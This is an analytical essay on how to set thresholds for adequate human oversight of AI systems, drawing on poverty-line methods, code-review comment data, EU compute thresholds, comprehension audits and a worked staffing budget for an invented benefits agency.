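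Predictability is still usable as a measure of understanding. Whether votes still change outcomes is also still usable as a political measure, although nobody has yet specified how to calculate it. Counts of overrides and interventions are useful only together with a measure of how many decisions warranted one. For example, a fall from 5.4 interventions to 3.3 is good if serious mistakes per session fell from six to three, but bad if they stayed at six.

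The ability to reverse a decision has the weakest data. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 percent of the agent actions it sampled were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But that figure describes single actions, and a company that could undo every change an agent made last week might still have nobody left who knows how to do the agent's job.

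## Fixed, relative and mixed lines applied to human influence

Over long periods, relative poverty lines have usually been stricter than fixed ones, because median incomes have grown in most decades. During Ireland's boom, the relative line almost doubled in seven years. Human influence over AI-run systems may fall instead. If it falls nearly everywhere, a line tied to the typical level falls too, and an organisation can stay above it every year while its staff see less and less of what its systems do.

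Medians also fell in Greece and Britain, but only for some years. A fall in influence could last longer if, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, competition drives it. In their account, companies that insist on strict human oversight lose out to companies that hand more control to AI, and governments face the same pressure from rival states. Rival organisations would then give up oversight at about the same time, so comparing them with one another would show little change.

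### Human comments on code

We can try this on real figures from software projects. When a programmer proposes a change to a program, a colleague can read it and attach comments to particular lines before the project accepts it. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) counted these comments in open-source AI projects, whose code and discussions are public. They covered 2,135 projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, from 179 AI developers and 45 larger organisations with some notable AI work.

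They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in general use, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. The projects accepted about 54,000 changes in the 2024 quarter and about 162,000 in the last quarter of the study.

Bodkin and colleagues classed 42 accounts as "fleet operators" because each had at least 300 accepted changes in a single quarter, which suggests automation. They sorted all other changes into those with and without traces of AI use, such as a note that Claude Code helped write the change. By the second quarter of 2026, 17 percent of all changes had such traces.

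The comment rate is the number of comments by people other than the author, per thousand lines, on changes that somebody reviewed. In early 2024 it was 3.96. By June 2026 it had fallen to 1.82 (46 percent of the early-2024 rate) for changes without detected AI use and to 1.44 (36 percent) for changes with it. For fleet operators it was 0.80. New projects joining the sample don't explain the decline. Among the 332 projects that were active in every quarter, the rate fell to 52 percent of its early-2024 level for changes without detected AI use and to 36 percent for changes with it.

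Comments are only an indirect sign of attention, because a reviewer who understands a good change may have nothing to say about it. The count leaves out reviewers' closing summaries and includes program-generated files that nobody would normally read. Some AI tools leave no trace, so the group "without detected AI use" must include a good deal of AI-written code. Open-source projects may also differ from the private work of the leading AI companies. Bodkin and colleagues treat a low comment rate as a reason to investigate, but they do not set a level at which understanding becomes inadequate.

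### Three lines through the same figures

The lines below are an illustration borrowed from poverty statistics, and Bodkin and colleagues do not propose them. For example, an inspector might have decided in early 2024 that the comment rate must not drop below 60 percent of normal.

If "normal" means the rate in early 2024, the line is fixed at 0.6 × 3.96, or 2.38 comments per thousand lines. If it means the current rate for changes without detected AI use, the inspector recalculates the line every month. That rate replaces the median here, although it is an average weighted toward projects with more code. The inspector could also combine the two, as the World Bank's societal line does, by using the relative line with a fixed floor. In the table, the floor is 40 percent of the early-2024 rate, or 1.58.

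| | Rate without detected AI use | Rate with AI use | Fixed line | Relative line | Relative line with floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 3.96 | none detected | 2.38 | 2.38 | 2.38 |
| October 2025 | 2.86 | 2.19 | 2.38 | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| December 2025 | 2.45 | 1.61 | 2.38 | 1.47 | 1.58 |
| March 2026 | 1.96 | 1.75 | 2.38 | 1.18 | 1.58 |
| June 2026 | 1.82 | 1.44 | 2.38 | 1.09 | 1.58 |

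Changes with AI use were already below the fixed line in October 2025. Changes without AI use fell below it in January 2026, when their rate was 2.25. By June, both groups were far below the line.

With the relative line, the inspector would have found neither group below the line in any of the nine months. By June the line had fallen to 27.6 percent of the early-2024 rate, and the rate for changes with AI use was well above it. That rate had dropped by a third since October, but so had the rate it was compared with. The rate for changes with AI use went from 77 percent of the rate for other changes in October to 79 percent in June, so their relative position had improved slightly.

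The fleet operators show the same effect more clearly. Their comment rate hardly changed between October and June, going from 0.75 to 0.80, but it rose from 26 to 44 percent of the rate for changes without detected AI use. If that rate kept falling and the fleet operators' rate stayed at 0.80, they would rise above the relative line once the rate for changes without detected AI use dropped below 1.33, even though nobody had reviewed their work any more closely.

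The floor takes over when 60 percent of the current rate is less than 40 percent of the old one, which happens once the current rate has fallen by more than a third, to below 2.64. It fell below that in December 2025. The mixed line stayed at 1.58 from then on, and in June changes with AI use were below it while other changes were still above it. The comparison group, changes without detected AI use, can't fall below the relative line however rarely anyone comments on them, because that line is 60 percent of their own rate. With the floor, they would fall below the line if their rate dropped below 1.58.

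The inspector could get a smoother line by adding a constant to a smaller share, for example 1.19 plus 30 percent of the current rate. This line also starts at 2.38 and falls to 1.74 by June, a drop of 27 percent, while the rate fell by 54 percent. In June the inspector would reach the same verdicts with this line as with the line that has a floor.

The results under both mixed lines depend heavily on the constants chosen. Changes with AI use would have passed in every month with a floor at 30 percent of the early-2024 rate, while both groups would have failed from March onwards with a floor at 50 percent. The floor under the World Bank's societal line reflects what poor countries' governments regard as a minimum, but comments on code have no such minimum because nobody has established how many are needed to keep serious mistakes out.

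### The measure matters as much as the line

The share of changes without detected AI use that a person reviewed, by contrast, was 77 percent in early 2024 and 79 percent in June 2026. A line fixed at 60 percent of the early-2024 share would be at 46 percent, well below that 79 percent and below the 71 percent for changes with AI use, so an inspector who relied on it would see nothing wrong with either group.

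That line would eventually have picked out the fleet operators. People reviewed about half of the operators' changes in early 2024 but only 20 percent in June 2026. Much of the drop comes from projects that were new or less active in 2024, since the share was still 44 percent in projects active throughout.

Fleet operators' share of accepted changes also grew, from 5 percent in early 2024 to 15 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Across all three groups, Bodkin and colleagues' counts imply that the share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 76 to 68 percent, although it rose slightly for changes without detected AI use. The number of changes accepted each month without human review rose from about 4,000 to about 16,000, partly because there were more projects. An inspector who looks only at ordinary contributors therefore misses the work that has moved to automated accounts.

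Comments per change would pass a line fixed at 60 percent of the early 2024 level. The average reviewed change got about 1.45 comments in early 2024 and 1.1 in June 2026, with or without detected AI use, which is a fall to 76 percent. Comments per thousand lines fell much further because changes got longer. The average reviewed change grew from about 370 lines in early 2024 to about 600 without detected AI use and 770 with it by June 2026.

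So a fixed line leads to opposite conclusions about the same reviewers, depending on whether the inspector divides their comments by lines of code or by changes. Comments per line of code seems the better measure if each extra line is another place where a mistake could occur, but comments per change seems better if the extra lines are mostly routine. The data don't show which is true, and the answer probably differs between projects.

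### Comparing with peers, the best, or the machines

The inspector's relative line compares changes made with AI to changes made without it. The second group is a poor baseline because it contains undetected AI use, and presumably more every month. Relative lines in other fields would also need a comparison group, and each choice has its own flaws.

The obvious comparison is with an organisation's peers. Suppose staff at five hospitals check 20, 30, 40, 50 and 80 percent of an AI system's decisions about patients. The table compares a line at 60 percent of the median rate with a line at 60 percent of the highest rate.

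| Share of decisions checked | Line at 60% of the median | Hospitals below | Line at 60% of the best | Hospitals below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start: 20, 30, 40, 50, 80 | 24 | 1 | 48 | 3 |
| All but the best halve: 10, 15, 20, 25, 80 | 12 | 1 | 48 | 4 |
| All halve: 10, 15, 20, 25, 40 | 12 | 1 | 24 | 3 |

The line based on the median doesn't register the decline in either case. The line based on the best hospital does, but only as long as that hospital withstands competition, which puts the most pressure on whichever hospital spends the most on checking. If the best hospital in the second row closed, the line would drop from 48 to 15, and three of the remaining four hospitals would pass without having changed anything.

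A line based on the best performer also lets one organisation strongly influence the standard for all the others. The hospital that checks 80 percent may treat unusually difficult cases, or it may check more than is useful. Either way, the three hospitals initially below the line could all have adequate oversight.

Another option is to compare people's work with the volume of AI output, as comments per thousand lines already roughly does. Bodkin and colleagues' counts show how demanding this standard is. Excluding fleet operators, reviewers wrote about twice as many comments in June 2026 as in an average month of early 2024, but the changes they reviewed contained 4.7 times as many lines. To match the early 2024 rate per line, they would have needed about 84,000 comments in June, but they wrote about 37,000. Even the fixed line, at 60 percent of that rate, would have required about 50,000.

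Output per person is growing as well. Among 337 regular contributors, the median code submitted rose from about 6,300 lines a quarter to 17,700. To meet a standard that rises in proportion to output, people would therefore have to either review a lot more code or produce less of it.

Unlike a comparison with peers, a line of this kind doesn't fall when organisations all neglect their reviews. But it counts every line of code equally, so supervisors who give a program the same review look half as attentive if the AI system writes it in twice as many lines.

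### The same choice in the regulation of AI models

Governments have already had to choose between fixed and relative lines for AI. Regulators want to scrutinize the most capable models more closely, and their rough guide to capability is the amount of computation used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a rule that compares a quantity with a set value and puts whoever exceeds it under more scrutiny. A poverty line works the same way, except that it is used to identify people below it.

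The European Union has a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Regulators presume that a model trained with more compute than this poses a systemic risk, which gives its developer additional duties. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can examine models, restrict access to the market, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. A 2023 American executive order required developers to report models above 10^26 FLOP, but it is no longer in force, according to *Beyond Training* (2026).

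The voluntary commitments that AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul use a relative definition instead. As *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) explains, they cover general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models each kind of threshold would cover. They projected that the world's total computing power for AI would grow by a factor of about 4.1 a year and estimated how much of it would go into training. They divided the training compute among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts.

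| | Total above 10^25 FLOP by the end of the year | Total above 10^26 FLOP by the end of the year | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 | 7 | 14 |
| 2026 | 77 | 24 | 15 |
| 2027 | 117 | 47 | 16 |
| 2028 | 165 | 81 | 15 |

The contrast is somewhat exaggerated because the fixed-threshold figures are running totals, while the relative-threshold figures are for single years. Subtracting each year's total from the next gives roughly 22 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and 48 in 2028. The yearly number still more than doubles, while the number of models near the largest one stays between 14 and 16.

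That stability follows largely from Kumar and Manning's assumption that the pattern of model sizes relative to the largest model will persist. Just as doubling every income leaves relative poverty unchanged, doubling the size of every model leaves the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest unchanged. The actual count was 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. Their 90 percent range for the coming years is also wide, from 6 to 35.

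The real counts for 2020 to 2023 all fell within the ranges the method "forecast". But the model was built using data from those same years, so this result supports the method less than a successful forecast of unseen years would.

A second forecast, from the research institute Epoch AI, points in the same direction. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its median forecast for models with more than a tenth of the largest model's training compute is 11 a year by 2030, with 3 and 56 in its more extreme scenarios. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold. Its own database uses both a relative line and a fixed one. A model is "frontier" if it was among the five largest at its release, and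 "large-scale" if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train, whatever the year.

### What has happened to the thresholds since

The forecasts for the fixed thresholds are hard to check because developers often don't publish how much computing power they used. Epoch AI has listed 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, two of them above 10^26, and another 22 that might be above 10^25. The newest models among the 33 are from mid-2025, so the list can't be used to test the forecast of 45 by the end of 2025.

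The political problem still arose, as expected. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models were expected to pass the EU's threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. An update wouldn't need a new law. The Commission can change the figure through a delegated act, without full approval by the European Parliament (*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, 2025).

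A relative threshold also requires data on the size of the largest model. The largest on Epoch AI's list is xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, at about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The list gives no figure for several other models, including OpenAI's o3. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the computing power used to train leading models has been doubling about every six months, so a reference model soon goes out of date. If developers did not disclose the size of newer models, a relative threshold would stop rising, and more models would exceed it than its designers intended.

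With Grok-3 as the reference, a threshold at a tenth of the largest model would be 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than four times the EU's. GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates at 2.1 × 10^25, is above the EU's threshold but would be below this one, although it can do everything it could at its release. Regulators worry about models above the threshold, so a relative threshold becomes more lenient as models grow, even though that growth is what causes the worry. A relative line for human influence has the same problem. The concern there is with people below the line, so the line becomes more lenient as human influence generally shrinks.

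Kumar and Manning think the choice between the two designs depends on whether the risk from a model comes from its absolute size or from its position relative to the largest. Much the same is true of influence. An absolute line suits the worry that nobody could stop a faulty system in time, since the danger is no smaller if other organisations couldn't either. But an inspector needs a comparison with the typical level if the worry is that some people have less say than others, for example that benefit claimants in one town get a human review and those in the next town don't. A relative line can also help an auditor with little time decide where to look. In June 2026 it would have pointed to the fleet operators.

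### The difficulties of a fixed line

A fixed line would have shown the decline in comments months before the line with a floor did. But it would also have three problems that poverty statisticians know well, and each is worse when measuring influence than when measuring income.

One problem is that the measure goes out of date. Poverty statisticians can be sure that people will still need money in twenty years, but reviewers may stop commenting on lines of code and check a system in other ways, such as writing precise specifications beforehand or questioning the AI agent about its work. Bodkin and colleagues suggest tracking these activities as well, along with the quality of documentation. A team that switched to them might understand its software well and still be far below a line based on comments. A team could also stay above the line by adding trivial comments.

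Thresholds for training compute have aged in a similar way. *Beyond Training* gives the example of a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in one design but only 10^24 in another, which compensates with more calculation each time somebody uses it. The second model would be below both the European and the American thresholds. The EU's threshold can therefore be too low, because it covers many models that are no longer exceptional, and also too high, because it misses small models that are exceptional, so raising or lowering it can't solve both problems.

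Regulators may also be pressed to move a line once people have fallen below it. By June 2026, a regulator with the fixed line of 2.38 would have had to either tell nearly every project in the study that its reviews were inadequate or change the line. Moving a poverty line to a recent year makes it stricter when incomes have grown, so officials have to explain an increase in poverty, but moving an influence line after influence has fallen makes it more lenient and hides the decline. The change would still look reasonable, since the World Bank and the British government revise their lines too. Resetting the line to 60 percent of the June 2026 rate would lower it from 2.38 to 1.09, and changes with AI use would pass.

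Some designers of compute thresholds plan for such changes from the start. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a threshold of 10^26 FLOP that is meant to rise over time so that it covers only a few models. Raising the threshold keeps the work manageable for regulators and also turns a fixed threshold into a relative one that moves in jumps.

A regulator could decide in advance what would justify lowering a line on human influence. Evidence that reviewers with better tools catch as many planted errors as before, while writing fewer comments, would be a good reason, but a fall in everyone else's comment rate would not. The regulator could also keep publishing results against the old line, as Eurostat does when it adds a base year.

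The last difficulty is that influence has no equivalent of purchasing power parities, which would convert comments on code into hospital checks or benefit appeals. A regulator could get around this by fixing each sector's line at 60 percent of its own level in 2024. That would protect sectors that started with good oversight, but it would not require the others to improve. If hospital staff checked 90 percent of an AI system's decisions in 2024 and a benefits office checked 10 percent, the hospital's line would be 54 percent and the office's 6 percent. The office could then leave 94 percent of its decisions unchecked and still pass.

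The starting level matters even within the software projects. Fleet operators had a comment rate of about 1.8 in early 2024, so a line at 60 percent of their own rate would be about 1.1, less than half the line for everyone else. In June 2026, their rate was slightly below this lower line too.

A common unit of influence wouldn't settle where to draw the line either. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which would prohibit training above a certain amount of compute. All four set their limits in FLOP, but the limits range from 10^24 to 10^27, a thousandfold difference. If experts disagree that much about a quantity they can all measure, they are unlikely to agree quickly on how much influence people need. Kulveit and colleagues list the point at which human influence becomes critically compromised as an open question.

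### Detection, blind spots and false alarms

Each design would pick up some losses of influence, overlook others, and raise some false alarms.

| Line | What it would detect | What it would miss | What it would wrongly flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at an earlier level | A decline that all organisations share | Work that moves outside the measure, such as changes from automated accounts | Teams that now check their systems in a different way |
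| Share of peers' current level | Organisations that do much worse than others | A decline that all organisations share | Adequate oversight among unusually thorough peers |
| Share of the best performer's level | A general decline, as long as the best holds out | A decline that includes the best performer | Organisations whose work needs less checking |
| In proportion to AI output | People falling behind a growing volume of work | Reviewers who keep up by commenting without understanding | Large amounts of routine output |
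| Share of peers' level, with a floor | A shared decline once it reaches the floor | The early part of that decline | Changed working methods, if the floor is out of date |

In the example, the typical comment rate could fall by a third before the floor had any effect, and by 60 percent before the typical change failed.

None of the designs measures whether a reviewer who comments on code has understood it. In June 2026 the fleet operators were below the fixed line, the relative line and the line with a floor, so choosing among these three doesn't change their classification. For changes with detected AI use, the classification depends on which line is chosen. A regulator could defend a particular floor only by showing what problems reviewers at that level still catch.

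## A needs budget for human control

A regulator who asks what problems reviewers can still catch has started to draw up a needs budget. As with a household budget, the designers first list what people must be able to do, then work out how much staff time and practice that takes. The result doesn't depend on what was normal in 2024 or on what other organisations do now, but someone has to decide what the list should include.

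### What people must be able to do

For an agency that uses an AI system to decide benefit claims, the list could look like this:

| People must be able to | Who needs this ability | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system | Staff responsible for its rules | They explain without AI help why it rejected a claim |
| Notice errors | Caseworkers who check decisions | They find errors planted by an auditor |
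| Contest a decision | Claimants | Someone with the power to change the decision hears the appeal in time |
| Stop the system | The manager on duty | The manager halts it in a drill, against the clock |
| Run the service without it | Trained caseworkers | They decide a batch of claims by hand |

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes what people need before they can intervene. An overseer must have the authority to act, the relevant skill, the willingness to use it and a correct understanding of the situation. Overseers who share the job must also coordinate, and the intervention must be feasible with the time and resources available.

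Suppose a caseworker notices that the system has started to reject every applicant who is paid weekly. The caseworker can't stop this without permission to halt the system, and even permission won't help if a halt takes three days to arrange and payments go out tomorrow. More skill would not solve either problem. Each condition for control therefore needs its own minimum, like each nutrient in the cheapest adequate diet. An average score would be misleading because it could hide a shortfall in one condition.

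To notice the problem, overseers must also receive the right information, spot it and interpret it correctly. A caseworker who sees one claim at a time may never find out about the weekly wages, because the pattern shows up only in the totals. Gaube and colleagues therefore want some people to watch single decisions, others to watch the system's behaviour over time, and others to enforce the rules. When they applied their framework to an AI hiring system, they found a risk that two official overseers would each leave the job to the other.

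The framework deals with people whose job is oversight. A claimant who wants to contest a decision needs other things, such as a reason they can understand and enough time to appeal. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) points out that how much understanding is enough depends on who needs it, what they need to understand and why. A claimant may only need to know which fact led to the rejection, while the agency as a whole needs people who can combine what they each know and keep doing so when colleagues leave. A database that contains the answer isn't enough if nobody knows how to use it.

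European law already has a list of this kind. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, quote the draft of the EU's AI Act, under which overseers of high-risk systems must be able to override or reverse an output and stop the system. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) criticizes such rules for requiring a human to be present without specifying how competent that human must be. This is slightly overstated, since the Act does expect overseers to understand a system's capabilities and limitations. But as Bodkin and colleagues note, the Act doesn't specify how well. It lists a need without setting an amount, like a household budget that includes winter coats but not how many.

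For the last item on the list, Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making. To restore it, an organisation has to maintain its staff's expertise, its institutional knowledge and its procedures for making decisions together. Boudreaux told RAND that even if people had the opportunity to take back control, they might no longer have the skills, and that AI systems built into many decision-making structures would be costly and complicated to remove.

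Moon and Boudreaux don't give a unit for this capacity. An agency could record what share of its decisions people could make by hand and how many days they would need to start.

### The oversight gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by Alan Chan and colleagues, compares what people need with what they have. It is about companies that use AI to do AI research, but the definition works elsewhere:

oversight gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved

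Oversight demand is how much oversight a process needs, and oversight achieved is how much it gets. Both include understanding the process as well as controlling it. Chan and colleagues also define oversight capacity, which covers the expertise, staff time and tools available. A company with a hundred trained reviewers has a lot of capacity, but achieves little oversight if they never have time to review anything.

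AI can widen or narrow the gap. Demand for oversight rises if AI systems produce more work to check, make more mistakes or take part in higher-stakes decisions, and it falls if they make fewer mistakes than people. Automation can free researchers to spend more time on oversight, but it can also lead a company to employ fewer of them. Those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors.

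Companies could track some of this by recording how researchers spend their time and how many defects turn up in AI-generated work. If defects become more frequent while the amount of review stays the same, demand has probably risen. This inference is weaker if existing checks catch human errors better than AI ones, a possibility Chan and colleagues raise.

They track changes in demand rather than its absolute level. Oversight costs money and can slow research, and people disagree about how much of either to accept in exchange for safety. By looking only at changes, Chan and colleagues avoid having to settle that disagreement:

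change in the gap = change in demand − change in oversight achieved

Suppose demand for oversight rises by 50 hours a week and oversight achieved rises by 20. The gap has widened by 30 hours, whether it started at zero or at 500. Tracking only the change in the gap is a sensible choice for metrics that companies with different views could all adopt, but it doesn't show when a regulator should step in. Bodkin and colleagues make the same criticism, asking what value of the metrics would indicate too much risk.

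### A minimum level of understanding

*Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding* (Lin, Ge and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Cognitive Integrity Threshold, the minimum understanding a person in a particular role needs to oversee an AI system. Someone above the threshold can check whether an output is right and not just plausible, reconstruct the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognise when a case has to go to someone else. Being good at one of these doesn't compensate for being unable to do another.

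The threshold is lower than being able to do the whole job without AI. Doctors must be able to work out which illnesses could explain a patient's symptoms and notice when the evidence contradicts the AI's recommendation, but they needn't be able to diagnose every patient on their own. An agency could therefore meet the threshold and still be unable to run its service without the AI system.

Lin and colleagues would test people without AI assistance to see whether they can cope when the system is unavailable or wrong. Doctors would review patient charts that contain deliberate errors, and programmers would diagnose planted bugs. If staff fall below the threshold, the organisation should redesign how they work with the system, change their role, limit the system's autonomy, or give the responsibility to people who can handle it.

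Lin and colleagues propose no pass mark. They leave the details to each field, and they answer the criticism that their concept is abstract by saying it forces designers to be specific. It does force designers to say what staff must understand, but a hospital and its regulator could both accept the concept and still disagree about whether a doctor who finds 14 of 20 planted errors is above the line.

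If oversight collapsed abruptly at some level of understanding, experiments could find that level. Lin and colleagues argue that oversight often does collapse this way, because AI assistance hides what people have forgotten until something unusual happens. But discovering the loss suddenly doesn't mean it happened suddenly, since a reviewer's skill could decline steadily for ten years without anyone noticing until the system failed.

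In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) find a critical threshold in a mathematical model of how people's capability changes as they delegate more to AI. They calibrated the model to education, medicine, navigation and aviation. It assumes that people forget what they don't practise and that learning requires some existing capability, so those who have lost too much may be unable to recover. These assumptions are plausible, but they make a point of no return more likely to appear in the results. A hospital would need data on its own staff to find out whether such a point exists there, and where it lies.

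### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues, who collected the code-review data, go further than Lin and colleagues by attaching consequences to a lack of understanding. They propose comprehension audits, in which independent auditors choose a piece of AI research work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and question the people responsible for it. The meeting resembles a thesis defence and might last up to 90 minutes. The people being questioned get short notice so that they can't cram, and they may use AI to find and display material but not to answer.

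Team members must show that they deeply understand the design, how the software behaves and how they made their decisions, and that they are familiar with the results. They don't have to explain an AI model's inner workings better than the rest of the industry can. The standard applies to the team as a whole, so each important aspect needs only one person who can answer questions about it. Auditors check whether the team had this understanding when it approved the work.

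| Result | Typical reason | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Someone could answer adequately on every aspect | None, apart from optional recommendations |
| Conditional pass | A gap in a less important part, or the recent departure of an expert | A manager must close the gap by a deadline |
| Failure | A critical gap, or weak understanding of an important part | The company pauses every release that depends on the work, even for internal use, until auditors confirm that the team has fixed the problem |
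| Repeated failures | A pattern within one unit | The unit may no longer release anything, and the company withdraws affected releases |

Teams can appeal, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. Individuals face no discipline for failing, which should make them less likely to hide what they don't know.

Auditors can't question everyone about everything, so they take a sample. If a share f of all work would fail and the auditors choose n pieces at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

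1 − (1 − f)^n

To have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure, auditors need 17 audits if the failure rate is 25 percent and 90 if it is 5 percent. The number of audits needed doesn't depend on how much work the company produces, which is a great advantage when AI multiplies output. But finding one failure doesn't show how common failures are. Auditors could find one in 17 audits whether the true rate was 1 percent or 25 percent.

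Nobody has yet tried comprehension audits, and Bodkin and colleagues describe the grading rules as immature. They propose a pilot of at least 22 audits over three months, without binding consequences. It would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, plus the work of giving the auditors access and training. One aim is for auditors who grade separately to agree on at least 90 percent of their ratings.

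That would show whether different auditors mean the same thing by "adequate understanding." The pass mark also needs separate evidence that teams that pass let fewer dangerous mistakes through than teams that fail.

### The cost of control at an invented agency

A needs budget can be calculated in staff hours even while the pass mark is uncertain. In an invented example, a benefits agency's AI system makes 200,000 decisions a month. Claimants appeal against 2 percent of them, and each appeal takes a caseworker 30 minutes. Staff also check a random 1 percent of all decisions, which takes 45 minutes per decision, and spend 500 hours practising how to decide claims by hand. Each member of staff has 120 hours a month for this work.

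| Monthly need | 200,000 decisions | 400,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 2,000 hours | 4,000 hours |
| Random checks | 1,500 hours | 3,000 hours |
| Manual drills | 500 hours | 500 hours |
| Total | 4,000 hours | 7,500 hours |
| Staff | about 33 | about 63 |

If the number of decisions doubles and the agency keeps its 33 staff, a line fixed at 33 shows no problem. Neither does a comparison with other agencies if their decisions have also doubled and their staffing hasn't changed. But the work now takes 7,500 hours a month and staff have time for only 4,000, which leaves an oversight gap of 3,500 hours.

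The need could rise to 7,500 hours, which is not quite double, because the drills take as long as before. It would rise less if the agency only wants the random checks to show how often the system is wrong, since 2,000 checks give almost the same precision for 400,000 decisions as for 200,000. With a true error rate of 2 percent, the estimate would usually be within about 0.6 percentage points of the true rate. The agency could keep the checks at 1,500 hours and would need 6,000 hours in total, or 50 staff. It would need more checks to find faults that affect only one region or one type of claim.

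Random checks correct very few mistakes. If 4,000 of the original 200,000 decisions are wrong, a 1 percent sample contains about 40 of them. Most of the other claimants with wrong decisions can get them corrected only by appealing, so the agency can't replace appeals with random checks.

The drills maintain skills but don't provide enough people to run the service. If a manual decision takes half an hour, 33 staff can make about 8,000 a month, or 4 percent of the usual 200,000. Deciding them all by hand would take 833 people. The agency therefore has to say which part of the service must survive without the AI system. If it wants to maintain emergency payments, and these make up 5 percent of decisions, it needs about 42 trained people, which is more than the 33 needed for everything else in the budget.

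### When checking gets faster

Suppose the agency, now making 400,000 decisions a month, gives its staff an AI tool that collects the evidence on each claim and halves the time each appeal or check takes. The staff time needed falls from 7,500 hours to 4,000, and the original 33 staff are enough again.

This is a real saving if people who use the tool catch as many planted errors as people who don't, including errors the tool doesn't point out. Chan and colleagues give reasons to think AI could help in this way. For example, AI agents leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor them continuously, which would be impractical or unacceptable with human employees.

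The tool saves less time than it appears to if it has the same weaknesses as the system. Suppose both misread payslips from small employers. The tool's summary will repeat the wrong income, and the caseworker will uphold a wrong decision in 15 minutes instead of 30. The claimant's appeal now depends on the tool, so somebody has to check the tool as well.

The agency could have a second person repeat a tenth of the appeals and checks without the tool. This would add 700 hours, for a total of 4,700, or about 39 staff. That is still far fewer than the 63 needed without the tool, so a good tool is worthwhile even with this extra work. But if the tool breaks down, the need returns to at least 7,500 hours, and the agency has enough staff for only part of the work.

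Dependence can also grow over several years. Acemoglu and colleagues (2026) describe an economic model in which AI advice improves people's decisions today but gives them less reason to learn. If the advice is accurate enough and people readily cut back their own effort, the knowledge they share eventually disappears. In the model, better advice can therefore leave society worse off, while better ways of pooling what people know always help. Bodkin and colleagues cite similar evidence about individuals from randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which programmers who learned a new software library with AI understood it less well and were worse at finding bugs. Those programmers were learning something new, so the results apply less to caseworkers with twenty years of experience than to the people who will replace them.

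Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, accept that overseers need better tools but don't think tools are enough. People need judgement to use an explanation, and relying heavily on AI can weaken that judgement. An explanation can also make people trust a wrong answer. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* suggests recording how well people perform on their own over time. The agency could do this in its drills and count the tool's full saving only while unaided results do not decline. If they do, the agency needs more than 500 hours of drills, which reduces the saving.

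### Who writes the list?

Experts have written most of these lists. Gaube and colleagues, for example, are twenty university researchers who developed their framework from a 2025 seminar. They know a lot about why overseers miss things, but claimants might ask for help that doesn't occur to researchers, such as a phone number that a person answers or assistance with the appeal form.

An agency could ask groups of claimants what should be on the list, as the researchers behind the British Minimum Income Standard ask parents and pensioners. Claimants are well placed to say what they need to contest a decision. Experts are still needed to work out how many random checks would reveal a fault in the system, because claimants are less likely to know that.

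### Overseers who don't intervene

Even with 63 staff, the agency has paid only for the capacity to oversee. Mitchell and colleagues argue that a human overseer's presence doesn't make oversight reliable, because people who approve one request after another stop paying close attention. They also think the work weakens the skills it requires. Some of their evidence comes from self-reports and a study of essay writing, so it isn't clear how strong the effect would be in a benefits office. Even if the effect is small, the distinction between capacity and actual oversight matters, because caseworkers who approve everything use up their 7,500 hours just as careful ones do.

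Mitchell and colleagues recommend planted errors, regular breaks, rotation between tasks and practice without AI. They would also have reviewers write down their own view before seeing the system's, and would stop rewarding them for speed. In the invented budget, if recording their own decision first added 10 minutes to each random check, staff would need about 330 more hours a month at 200,000 decisions, or nearly three more people.

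Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring the overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure can stop working once people have a reason to aim for it. If caseworkers' pay depended on finding planted errors, they might learn to recognize those and overlook the real ones.

### When the agency can't meet the need

An agency with 33 staff and 7,500 hours of work will be tempted to shorten the list. Appeals alone would now take up all 4,000 hours, so it might drop the random checks and the drills. Its published need would then be 4,000 hours, the same as before the increase in decisions, and the oversight gap would seem to have disappeared.

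The method for separating price changes from changes to a household budget can also separate the effect of the new number of decisions from the effect of the new list. The old list would require 3,500 more hours at the new number of decisions, and switching to the new list saves 3,500. If the agency had to publish both figures and give a reason for each item it removed, people could judge whether the drills had become unnecessary or there was just not enough time for them.

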